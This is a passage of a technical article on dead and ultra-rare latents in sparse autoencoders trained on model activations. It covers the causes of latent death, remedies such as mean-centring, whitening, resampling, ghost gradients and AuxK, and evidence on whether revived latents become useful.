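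The bias learns slowly because its effect on a pre-activation doesn't grow with the size of the input, whereas an encoder weight's effect does. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a bias entry would need around 10 million steps to reach 1,000. But a change of 0.0001 in an encoder weight that multiplies an input of 1,000 moves the pre-activation by 0.1 in one step. The live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean long before the bias does. Little of the mean then remains in the reconstruction error, so the bias loses most of its gradient.

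Simon and colleagues confirmed this second effect by freezing every weight except the bias. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias then covered 99% of the distance in about 120,000 steps. When the latents were also trained, it covered only about 87% in a million steps.

It follows that $\gamma$ determines how many latents start dead, while the absolute size of the mean determines how long recovery takes. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents start dead in both. However, the mean vector has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in ESM3. After equal amounts of training, the dead share had dropped to 83% in ESM3 and was still 98% in AlphaFold3. (That is higher than the 72% in the opening comparison, which apparently comes from autoencoders trained with an auxiliary loss.)

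The shrinking that revives outranked latents also kills some live ones, and more of them at higher $\gamma$, because latents that reconstruct a larger mean need larger activations and later shrink further. At $\gamma = 14$, about 29 latents became permanently negative for every drop of 100 in the number that were merely outranked. This rose to 50 at $\gamma = 20$ and about 100 at $\gamma = 30$, where there was almost no net recovery. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the outranked share fell by 79 percentage points while the permanently negative share rose by 76.

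AuxK, an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, prevents many of these new deaths. It gives outranked latents with positive pre-activations a gradient, which keeps those pre-activations from falling below zero. Up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, this almost eliminated the new deaths on synthetic data. But AuxK applies ReLU before computing its reconstruction, so a latent with a negative pre-activation gets no gradient from it. AuxK also doesn't speed up the bias, which followed nearly the same path with and without it at every $\gamma$ tested. At $\gamma = 30$ or more, most of the permanently negative latents were negative from the start, and AuxK helps much less.

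One synthetic run at $\gamma = 40$ fits this account less well, because AuxK brought the dead count close to zero after about 800,000 steps. But in a sweep of learning rates at the same $\gamma$, AuxK left more than 84% of latents dead at every rate except the highest. The result may have differed at the highest rate because the bias also moves further per step.

### Starting the bias at the mean

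If the offset causes the deaths, removing it before training should prevent them. This can be done by initialising $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the average activation, which adds no computation afterwards. Simon and colleagues found that this mean-centring alone reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. In the ESM3 layer with a $\gamma$ of about 8, roughly 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, while the centred autoencoder had almost no dead latents throughout training.

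Bricken and colleagues had already started their bias at the mean in 2023, but later Anthropic recipes dropped this step. Gao and colleagues centred their activations and said only that it helped training. A related method that Anthropic described in January 2025 sets each latent's encoder bias so that the latent fires at a chosen rate from the start, which also compensates for its shift. $\gamma$ adds a way to tell in advance which layers need such a correction.

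Centring also gave better dictionaries. Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, and counted how many each ESM3 autoencoder captured. A concept counted as captured if a probe on at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that are found.

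| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. Quadrupling the uncentred dictionary added only 12 concepts, as expected if most of the extra latents were dead. However, a low dead count doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Rescaling the ESM3 activations to a standard length, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet, reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the resulting dictionary captured fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline.

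The average can be a poor choice of centre. In 4 of the 19 models, a few tokens have such long activation vectors that they pull the average away from where most tokens lie. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. A few extreme vectors hardly move it because it uses plain distances rather than squared ones. In one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents started dead without centring, 89% with the bias at the average, and none with the bias at the geometric median. In the other 15 models the two centres nearly coincided, so Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median as the default. They estimate it from only 500 tokens.

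Centring also reduces dead latents in autoencoders with other sparsity rules, but it can leave too many latents active. With JumpReLU, the dead share on the vision model DINOv2-L fell from 63% to zero at about the intended sparsity. On AlphaFold3 it also fell to zero, but more than 640 latents were active per input, compared with a target of 64.

### When the variance lies in too few directions

Centring left most latents dead in one of the mid-network layers that Simon and colleagues used for their main comparison, a layer of the DNA sequence model Evo1. About 96% of its latents started dead, and centring reduced this only to 73%. After training, about 58% were still dead. These latents were dead because they were never among the top $k$. Permanently negative pre-activations caused none of the remaining deaths, since centring had removed the offset.

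Most latents start dead because the activations vary around their mean almost entirely along a few directions. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance they carry, and in this layer 4 of the 4,096 carry 99% of it. Nearly all pre-activations are therefore mixtures of the same four numbers. Suppose two latents have pre-activations of $3s$ and $s$, where $s$ varies across inputs. When $s$ is positive, the first latent outranks the second, and when $s$ is negative, neither fires. With enough latents like the first, the second never reaches the top $k$, even though its pre-activation is often positive.

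A common measure of this concentration is the effective rank,

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \log p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is component $j$'s share of the total. It equals the number of dimensions if all components are equally strong and 1 if a single component carries everything. Simon and colleagues compute the shares from variances and suggest that centring is not enough when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. Their own measurements make this a warning sign rather than a rule. For each model they examined the layer where centring worked worst, and eight of these layers were below 2%. Centring left 21–73% of latents dead in five of them, but no more than 2.3% in the other three.

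PCA whitening removes the imbalance directly. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation:

$$x' = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and $D$ holds their variances. All directions then have equal variance, and no latent starts with an advantage. Whitening brought the initial dead share to zero in every model tested. On Evo1, partial whitening was enough. Simon and colleagues replaced each variance $\lambda$ with $\lambda^{1-\alpha}$ and increased $\alpha$ gradually, and the deaths fell steadily, reaching zero at an $\alpha$ of about 0.6. At that setting, a component that originally had 1,000 times as much variance as another still has about 16 times as much. This gradual response is stronger evidence that uneven variance causes the deaths than a correlation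 between layers would be. Rescaling each original dimension separately, without the rotation, left 49% dead because it doesn't remove the correlations between dimensions.

If the autoencoder's loss is computed on whitened activations, directions with little variance count as much as those with a lot, and some of the low-variance directions may be noise. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy on classification tasks using a single latent rose from about 0.75 to 0.81 for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, while the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell by about 0.04. Scores on two tests of whether removing particular latents has specific effects improved strongly for ReLU autoencoders but not significantly for TopK. However,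 they converted the output back to the original scale before computing the reconstruction loss, so their results don't directly show what happens when the loss gives every direction equal weight.

### Starting latents where the data is

Changing the latents' starting directions can also help, without altering the data or the loss. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for attention outputs, the vectors that a transformer's attention blocks add to the residual stream. They found that attention outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for the residual stream and the outputs of the MLP blocks (the transformer's other main component). In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the language-model performance lost by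 deleting the attention output, while the residual stream needed 97%. The effective-rank percentages are not comparable with the 2% threshold above, because Wang and colleagues use standard deviations instead of variances, which gives higher values. For two components whose variances differ by a factor of 100, the effective rank is 1.36 by their definition and 1.06 by the variance-based one.

Attention outputs also had far more dead latents than the residual stream. At layer 7, with 32,768 latents and 64 active per token, 76% were dead for the attention output and 0.06% for the residual stream. But effective rank can't be the whole explanation. With 32 active latents, 46% were dead for the residual stream at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks were almost identical (3,611 and 3,634 out of 4,096). Wang and colleagues describe the causal mechanism as unresolved. Their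 autoencoders started with all biases at zero, so a large mean could have contributed to some of the deaths.

Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of activations, subtract the mean and find the principal components.
2. Keep the strongest ones, by default 768 out of 4,096.
3. Draw random decoder vectors and project them onto the space these components span.
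4. Set each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector.

Training then proceeds as usual, and the latents can move out of this space. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 latents and $k = 50$, an average of 16,144 latents were dead under standard initialisation, 55 with AuxK and 4 with the new initialisation. The extra live latents seem of ordinary quality. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each dictionary, 31 from the new method and 30 from the standard one had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions.

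The method made little difference on the residual stream, where the variance is already well spread. It failed on Evo1, where a few components dominate the variance. Simon and colleagues found that any reasonably large selection of components still included those few. Keeping only one or two components prevented the deaths, but every latent then started on the same line or plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

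It also works poorly with another defence against dead latents, training schedules that begin with many active latents and gradually reduce the number. During the early phase, the latents drift out of the space they started in and lose the advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest training on a lower-dimensional version of the activations until the autoencoder reaches the target sparsity, then switching to the full space.

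At about a million latents, the new initialisation alone still left many dead. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to stale momentum in Adam, which sets the size of each step from running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Both averages decay while a latent isn't firing, but the first decays faster. With the settings they used, a latent that fires once after a long gap has each of its weights moved by about three times the learning rate at once, and by about thirty times in total over the following steps, even if it doesn't fire again. This jump can easily stop the latent from ever firing again. SparseAdam avoids this by updating a latent's weights and averages only when its gradient is nonzero. Combined with the new initialisation, it cut the dead share at a million latents from 87% to below 1%.

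The method with the fewest dead latents did not always reconstruct best. For the attention output of layer 7, AuxK left 98 latents dead and active subspace initialisation left 5,308, probably because 768 components were too many for that layer's lower effective rank. Yet active subspace initialisation had the lower normalised reconstruction error, 0.289 compared with 0.298. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of the latents AuxK revives contribute little to the reconstruction.

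## How are dead latents brought back into use?

Ordinary training can't revive a dead latent, because it gives the latent no gradient. A remedy has to either overwrite the latent's weights, as resampling does, or add a loss term that gives the latent a gradient while it is inactive, as ghost gradients and AuxK do. More recent training recipes are designed mainly to keep latents from dying.

### Resampling

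Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders for 1 million steps with 8,192 activation vectors per batch, and reset the dead latents at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000. Each reset has six parts:

1. Find every latent that hasn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the current loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Draw one of these inputs for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss.
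4. Scale the drawn input to length one and use it as the latent's new decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder vector the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Clear the running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for every weight and bias changed.

Squaring the loss concentrates the resets on the inputs with the highest loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn. Because the new latent's encoder vector is short, the latent fires on the input it was copied from at about a fifth of the strength of a typical live latent pointing the same way. It therefore changes the existing reconstruction only slightly.

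The calculations add little compute, since four passes over 819,200 inputs come to about 0.04% of the 8 billion vectors used in training. Instability is a bigger problem. Bricken and colleagues report sudden spikes in the loss after each reset, and training diverged when they resampled too often. One likely reason is that many latents start from similar inputs. Five new latents copied from near-identical inputs, each firing at a fifth of normal strength, would together add the whole input to the reconstruction a second time.

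The resampling method worked better than leaving dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. It lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the right-hand peak of the density histogram, where almost all latents were interpretable. Bricken and colleagues suggest that each reset gives the network another chance to find a promising direction.

All four resets fall in the first tenth of training, so a latent that dies at step 95,000 stays dead for the remaining 905,000 steps. Resampling also almost never resets the mostly uninterpretable latents in the left-hand peak, because the window covers about 102 million activation vectors, and a latent with a density of 1 in 10 million fires about ten times in that window.

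Resampling can also create duplicate latents, especially in large dictionaries. It sets a dead latent's decoder vector to a copy of a whole input, including the part that live latents already reconstruct, and it can pick the same input for two dead latents. Some duplicates are certain if there are more dead latents than the 819,200 inputs it picks from. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that large dictionaries trained with the 2023 setup often had many dead latents or many nearly identical ones, but didn't report how much of the duplication came from resampling.

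At moderate sizes, though, resampling keeps dead counts low. Gao and colleagues compared their TopK autoencoders with ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small, and used resampling to reset the ReLU autoencoders' dead latents four times during training. The ReLU autoencoders generally had as few dead latents as the TopK ones, or fewer.

### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, usually called ghost grads, to replace resampling. The autoencoder makes a second forward pass on each input without resetting anything, using only the latents that have been inactive for 2 million tokens. In this pass an exponential replaces ReLU, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation has some output.

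Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error left by the ordinary pass and $D$ the set of dead latents. The ghost pass computes

$$u = \sum_{i \in D} \exp(z_i)\, v_i, \qquad s = \frac{\|e\|}{2\,\|u\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = c\,\|e - s\,u\|_2^2.$$

The factor $s$ scales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the error. The factor $c$ makes the ghost loss equal in size to the ordinary reconstruction loss. Both count as constants when the gradient is computed, which gives

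$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial z_i} = -2\,c\,s\,\exp(z_i)\; v_i \cdot (e - s\,u).$$

The gradient on a dead latent's pre-activation is never zero merely because the latent is inactive. It raises the pre-activation of any dead latent whose decoder vector overlaps more with the error than with the dead latents' combined output. The gradient on the decoder vector turns it towards the part of the error that the ghost pass leaves unexplained. Some of the error always remains, because the combined output is only half as long as the error, even when both point in exactly the same direction.

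The dead latent in the earlier two-dimensional example shows both effects. Its pre-activation on token A, (1, 0), had fallen to −0.02, and its decoder vector had an overlap of 0.61 with A. If it is the only dead latent and no other latent fires on A, the error is (1, 0). One ghost step at the same learning rate of 0.1 then raises the pre-activation to about 0.015, so the latent fires again, and raises the overlap to 0.70. The decoder vector turns much further than it did in the step that killed the latent, because the exponential gives the latent an activation of almost 1 in the ghost pass, compared with 0.1 when it last fired.

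Even so, the next ordinary step would deactivate the latent again. With a penalty of 1.6, firing lowers the loss only if the latent's overlap with the unexplained part of A exceeds 0.8, and it would need more ghost steps to turn its decoder vector that far. A method that reactivated latents without turning their decoder vectors would keep reactivating the same ones.

Anthropic found that autoencoders trained this way had very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. Training them took roughly twice the computation. Anthropic argued that this could still be worthwhile, because more than half the latents in a very large autoencoder could be dead even with resampling. If exactly half are dead, the two methods use the same total computation to get the same number of live latents, because an autoencoder trained this way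 needs half as many latents but twice the computation for each.

#### A helpful bug

A month later, Anthropic found that its code had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost loss had applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also reported that ghost grads had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in its first experiments on larger ones, and that it didn't understand well when or why they helped.

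A plausible explanation for the bug came from a replication. In Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked out the gradient for a single dead latent and noticed that its size was inversely proportional to the number of dead latents. This happens because the factor $s$ scales the dead latents' combined output to half the error's length. A million dead latents would share that output, but a single one has to supply all of it, however negative its pre-activation, so its update is orders of magnitude larger. There is no obvious reason why the size of the update a latent needs should depend on how many others are dead.

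Multiplying the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead corrects this. The correction consistently improved results, and it also removed the benefit of the bug. Rajamanoharan tried counting all latents as dead for periods of 0 to 100,000 steps. Longer periods gave better results with the original loss but made little difference with the corrected one. He conjectures that the bug had helped by spreading the ghost loss over more latents, which made each update smaller.

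#### Alive, but not better than resampling

Google DeepMind's comparison with resampling was less favourable to ghost grads than Anthropic's. It measured how much of the language model's performance was preserved, at a given L0, when the autoencoder's output replaced the original activations. The original ghost grads kept latents alive and did better than training without any remedy, but typically did worse than resampling. The corrected version performed about as well as resampling. These results held from a one-layer model up to Pythia-2.8B, which has 2.8 billion parameters.

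The ranking also depended on where in the model the activations came from. Resampling did relatively better on the activations of MLP neurons, while ghost grads did relatively better on the MLP layer's output. This surprised researchers at Google DeepMind, since the output is just a linear transformation of the neuron activations plus a constant. Imperfectly tuned settings could explain the difference.

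Ghost grads could also make training fail when the sparsity penalty was very small, though such autoencoders have too many active latents to be useful. Training also diverged occasionally when a latent marked as dead fired strongly, because the exponential turns a pre-activation of 20 into an activation of nearly 500 million. A short window is likely to mark some working latents as dead, since a latent that fires on one token in a million has a 14% chance of not firing in 2 million tokens. Google DeepMind fixed the divergence by capping the exponential at 1, which doesn't affect latents whose pre-activations are negative.

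The slowdown was smaller than Anthropic had estimated. The second decoder pass made each training step 50% slower, but the whole run took at most about 25% longer because loading data took up much of the time. Even so, Google DeepMind saw no compelling reason to stop using resampling by default.

In March 2024, Anthropic reported that after bug fixes and other changes to its training, several of its earlier improvements, including ghost grads, no longer made a meaningful difference. The autoencoders trained with the new setup had few dead latents left to revive.

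### AuxK

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues follows the same idea as ghost grads but is simpler and cheaper. It marks a latent as dead after 10 million silent tokens. On each token it takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct the error:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k_{\text{aux}}(D)} \max(z_i, 0)\, v_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2.$$

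Gao and colleagues usually set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512 and $\alpha$ to 1/32. They recommend a $k_{\text{aux}}$ near half the number of dimensions in the activation vector, but found that neither setting needs careful tuning. They also normalise the auxiliary loss separately for each token, because the size of the error changes during training.

The auxiliary loss adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses the pre-activations, and computing those is the part of training that takes the most computation. In very large runs the auxiliary loss occasionally produced an invalid number, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero when this happened to keep the run from collapsing.

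AuxK gives latents that TopK has excluded another way to train. It ranks them only against other dead latents and selects 512 instead of 32. In the GPT-2 dictionary of about 2 million latents, TopK selects the average latent about twice per batch. If 90% of the dictionary were dead, AuxK would select the average dead latent about 36 times per batch, though each of these selections counts for less because of the 1/32 weight.

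Unlike ghost grads, which use every dead latent on every token, AuxK trains a dead latent only on tokens where its pre-activation is high compared with those of other dead latents. This should encourage different latents to specialise in different parts of the reconstruction error.

The 10-million-token window also sets a rough lower limit on density. A latent that fires less than once per 10 million tokens is repeatedly classed as dead, and each time the auxiliary loss trains it again.

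#### Matching the encoder to the decoder

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to the combination of AuxK and starting each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector. When they trained a 2-million-latent dictionary with either measure or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally declined for the rest of training. Starting the vectors parallel also substantially reduced the reconstruction error.

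Matching the encoder and decoder vectors helps because of how TopK selects latents. When TopK keeps 32 of about 2 million latents, it selects one with a random encoder vector only if its pre-activation is more than 4 standard deviations above average (assuming activations vary equally in all directions). If the decoder vector is parallel to the encoder vector, its overlap with the input is equally far above average, so firing reduces the error from the start. If the decoder vector is random, its overlap is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half of the selected latents would make the reconstruction worse, and training would push their activations down.

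In the largest run, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, 7% of latents remained dead, or more than a million. Gao and colleagues didn't have the computing power to train this autoencoder to convergence. Longer training might have reduced that number, since dead counts were still falling late in their smaller runs.

#### Latents with negative pre-activations

AuxK applies a ReLU, so it gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. This is why it helps so little on activations with a very large mean. Mean-centring removes the large mean, and changing the auxiliary loss is another option.

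Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, tried several replacements for ReLU while training autoencoders on two models that process both images and text. Using the raw pre-activations, including negative ones, made the auxiliary reconstruction 7–14 times larger than the error it was supposed to match. They also considered softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, but it outputs about 0.69 when the pre-activation is zero, and these values add up over a large dictionary. They chose a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01.

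The paper's evidence that a leaky ReLU revives dead latents is thin. In a synthetic test with latents whose pre-activations were always negative, ReLU gave a gradient of exactly zero and leaky ReLU gave a nonzero one. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that such latents recover in a real model.

Leaky ReLU also may not always revive dead latents. Anthropic chose the exponential for ghost grads because both its output and its slope are positive. Leaky ReLU has a positive slope too, but its output is negative below zero. A latent with a slightly negative activation therefore reduces the auxiliary loss by turning its decoder vector away from the error, which is the wrong direction for a latent that is about to fire. If the decoder vector already points away from the error, the gradient pushes the pre-activation further down. A factor of 0.01 keeps these effects small, but it also weakens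 the signal meant to revive the latent.

Yao and colleagues had a second problem with dead latents, which a different remedy solved. Their autoencoders have 8,192 latents and several training goals besides reconstruction, including one that aligns phrases with regions of an image. When they trained with a strong version of this goal from the first step, 41% of the latents died. Adding a load-balancing loss, which discourages activity from concentrating in a small part of the dictionary, didn't prevent this. What helped was training for reconstruction alone first and adding the other goals later:

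| Reconstruction-only training beforehand | Dead latents out of 8,192 |
|---|---|
| None | 3,371 (41%) |
| 2,000 steps | 1,927 (24%) |
| 6,000 steps | 142 (1.7%) |
| Full first stage | 56 (0.7%) |

This probably works for the same reason as a gradually increasing sparsity penalty, by giving latents time to find a useful direction first.

### Preventing deaths

Bricken and colleagues say that more latents die when the learning rate is too high, batches are too small, training runs for too many steps, or the data is repetitive, such as when many tokens come from the same document. The choice of optimiser also affects the number of dead latents. To vary each batch, they took only 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts and shuffled them together.

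The recipe Anthropic published in April 2024 addresses several of these conditions. It introduces the sparsity penalty gradually, starts with matched encoder and decoder vectors, limits the overall size of the gradient at each step, and reduces the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. Smaller steps near the end make it less likely that an update will kill a working latent when little time remains to revive it. With under 1% of latents dead, Anthropic found that neither resampling nor ghost grads reduced the loss further. It reported no difficulties with dictionaries of up to several million latents, though this success didn't carry over to Claude 3 Sonnet.

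#### Starting at a target firing rate

Anthropic's recipe of January 2025 adds two measures aimed directly at dead latents. The first sets each latent's encoder bias $b_i$ from a sample of data before training, so that

$$\Pr\big[w_i \cdot x + b_i > \theta_i\big] = \frac{10{,}000}{M},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the latent's JumpReLU threshold and $M$ the size of the dictionary. Every latent then starts with the same density, and about 10,000 latents are active on each input. In a dictionary of a million latents, the starting density is 1%. With the recipe's batch size of 32,768, each latent fires about 330 times in the first batch, so all of them receive plenty of gradient. The sparsity penalty then rises from zero over the whole of training, instead of the first 5% as before, and gradually brings the number of active latents down.

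The second measure is what Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, a small penalty on every latent that doesn't fire. If the shortfall is measured from the pre-activation, as the name suggests, it can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \max(\theta_i - z_i,\, 0)\,\|v_i\|_2, \qquad \lambda_P = 3 \times 10^{-6}.$$

Unlike AuxK, which acts only on latents that have been silent for millions of tokens, this loss also acts on underused latents that are still alive, and on well-used ones whenever they are silent. $\lambda_P$ therefore has to be tiny. A latent with a density of 1 in 10,000 gets 9,999 small upward pushes for every time it fires, and if its decoder vector has length one, these pushes add up to about 0.03.

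The pre-act loss pushes a dead latent equally hard whether or not the latent could help reduce the current error. On its own, this loss raises the bias and moves the encoder vector towards the average activation, which doesn't indicate what the latent should represent. The reconstruction loss has to supply a useful direction once the latent starts firing. Anthropic found the pre-act loss extremely helpful against dead latents and considers the bias initialisation important too, but did not publish the number of dead latents with and without them.

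#### The optimiser

SparseAdam, which Wang and colleagues combined with their subspace initialisation, is the clearest case of an optimiser change reducing dead latents. Other changes to Adam have weaker support. Adam's $\beta_1$ setting controls how long past gradients influence later steps. Google DeepMind set it to zero, so that only the current gradient determines the direction, and got equal or better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Anthropic had recommended the same change but later found that it no longer mattered.

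When a latent fires after a long period of inactivity, Adam moves its weights by a total of about thirty times the learning rate. Setting $\beta_1$ to zero makes this whole movement happen in a single step instead of spreading it over the following ones, so it doesn't remove the sudden jump.

Epsilon is a less visible setting in Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its past size. Adam adds this small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient is normally averaged over the batch, so if a latent fires on just one of 131,072 tokens, its gradient is divided by 131,072. A gradient of 0.001 becomes about $8 \times 10^{-9}$, which is below the common default epsilon of $10^{-8}$, so Adam's updates to rare latents become smaller than intended. Gao and colleagues used an epsilon of $6.25 \times 10^{-10}$ in many experiments, and an even smaller one in some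 of their largest runs, so that small gradients would still have their full effect. They didn't report how this affected the number of dead latents.

### Do revived latents become useful?

A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens no longer counts as dead, whatever it represents. For every method that marks latents as dead, a low dead count therefore does not guarantee that the latents are useful. There is some evidence that reviving latents helps. Resampling increased the number of interpretable latents for Bricken and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues found much worse reconstruction when they left latents dead. However, the original ghost grads kept latents alive and still did worse than resampling, and AuxK reconstructed one layer less well than subspace initialisation did, despite leaving fewer latents dead.

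AuxK and ghost grads train dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, some of which may be noise. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error levels off as dictionaries grow, which unstructured noise in the activations would explain. A revived latent that fitted some of this noise would slightly lower the training loss but wouldn't correspond to any feature of the model.

Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of usefulness when dictionaries have different numbers of live latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with an entry for every direction could reconstruct every input perfectly using a single active latent, but would reveal nothing about structure. Comparing dictionaries with the same number of live latents, as Anthropic did for ghost grads, avoids this problem.

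The choice of measure also matters when judging the language model's performance. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by replacing the activations with zeros. Zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, so small gains from revived latents would be hard to see. By another measure, GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted performed like a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

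Tests of individual latents are more informative. The simplest is to remove one latent and measure how much the reconstruction error rises. Google DeepMind found that the length of a latent's decoder vector, which takes little compute to measure, can roughly track this rise. It let decoder vectors be shorter than length one and added a slight pressure towards smaller weights. A productive latent's decoder vector stays long because the latent can then achieve the same output with a smaller activation, which reduces the L1 penalty. For an unproductive latent, nothing offsets the pressure towards smaller weights, so its vector shrinks. The lengths separated into two groups that roughly matched how much each latent contributed. The change did not affect the autoencoder's quality, but a revived latent that ended up in the short group would probably be contributing little.

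A latent can reduce the reconstruction error without representing anything the language model uses, so a second test measures its effect on the model's predictions. If revived latents only fitted noise, their effects should be weak or widely spread. In April 2024, Anthropic set latents' activations to zero or doubled them in a four-layer model, and compared the rise in the model's loss with the effect of other changes of the same size. The preliminary results suggested that the model was more sensitive to the latents' directions than expected by chance. Gao and colleagues found that the effects of removing a latent were spread over the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for removing a single dimension of the residual stream.

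Whether a latent has a clear meaning is a separate question, and a loose test can get it wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on the word stop" covers every firing and scores highly on a common automated test, but the latent doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. A good test also checks for predicted firings that don't occur.

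*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) applies a demanding version of this. Bouchacourt and Brison trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of medical text, which are vectors that represent whole passages and are used in search. A language model described each latent based on the passages and queries that activated it, then used the description to predict whether the latent would fire on other texts, including texts from five collections not used in training. A latent was described only if at least five passages and five queries activated it, and scored only if at least one further text did. In one dictionary of 3,072 latents, 2,379 met these conditions on the original collection. The other 693 fired too rarely for anyone to establish what they represent, though they can't all be called dead.

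To test what revival achieves, one could record which latents died and came back, then compare them with latents of similar density that never died. This doesn't require evaluating the whole dictionary. Matching on density is important because a latent that fires often will usually reduce the total error more than a rare one, even if both represent their features equally well.

The live latents in a dictionary can still be useful when many of the others are dead. Google DeepMind trained an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 XL and considered it a poor one, partly because most of its latents were dead. But one live latent responded to anger, and adding its decoder vector to the residual stream made the model's text angrier. This damaged the model's general performance less than an established method that used the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm".

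## Are ultra-rare latents failed latents or detectors of rare contexts?

A latent that fires once in several million tokens may be one that training has almost switched off, or it may respond to something that rarely appears in text. Bricken and colleagues expected to find the second kind, since they assumed that language models contain features of many densities. They used a very large training set partly to give the autoencoder enough examples of the rare ones. As their dictionaries grew, they did find rarer interpretable latents. But they could interpret almost none of the latents in the left-hand peak of their histogram, which fire on about 1 in 10 million tokens. They tentatively named this group the "ultralow density cluster".

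### A cluster with its own signature

In many small experiments, density alone separated the ultra-rare latents from the ordinary ones. In runs with many latents and a strong sparsity penalty, the two groups overlapped in density, so Bricken and colleagues also needed each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors to separate them.

For ordinary latents, the dot product of the encoder and decoder vectors was close to 1, as it should be if a latent reconstructs what it detects. If an input contains the decoder vector $v$ at strength $a$, the encoder vector $w$ produces an activation of $a\,(w \cdot v)$, which equals $a$ only if $w \cdot v = 1$. In the ultra-rare cluster, the dot products were spread widely around zero, so what these latents added to the reconstruction had little to do with what made them fire. Their biases were also strongly negative.

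Bricken and colleagues concluded that the cluster of ultra-rare latents was probably an artifact of training the autoencoder rather than a property of the language model. Longer training killed more of them. Anthropic later added that in very wide autoencoders most latents ended up in this cluster.

### The same encoder vector many times over

For his replication, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on a one-layer language model with 2,048 MLP neurons. None of its latents were dead, but about 60% had densities below 1 in 10,000, compared with about 7% in the main dictionary of Bricken and colleagues. Nanda suggested that his simpler resampling, which gave latents new random weights, might explain the difference. Removing all of these ultra-rare latents lowered his reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%.

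In Nanda's autoencoder, 97.5% of the ultra-rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the group's average encoder vector. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and for random vectors with 2,048 entries it typically differs from zero by about 0.02. The latents therefore tended to fire together, and on one input 95% of them fired. Their decoder vectors had no common direction, and Anthropic later described them as indistinguishable from random.

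If many latents detect the same thing, one decoder vector should be enough, so this arrangement makes little sense as a way to reconstruct activations. Still, a second autoencoder with a different random seed learned almost the same shared encoder direction; the average directions in the two autoencoders had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the language model, but he could not work out what it meant. When he trained an autoencoder whose weights had to stay perpendicular to this direction, it formed a new ultra-rare cluster around a different one.

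### Latents that die ever more slowly

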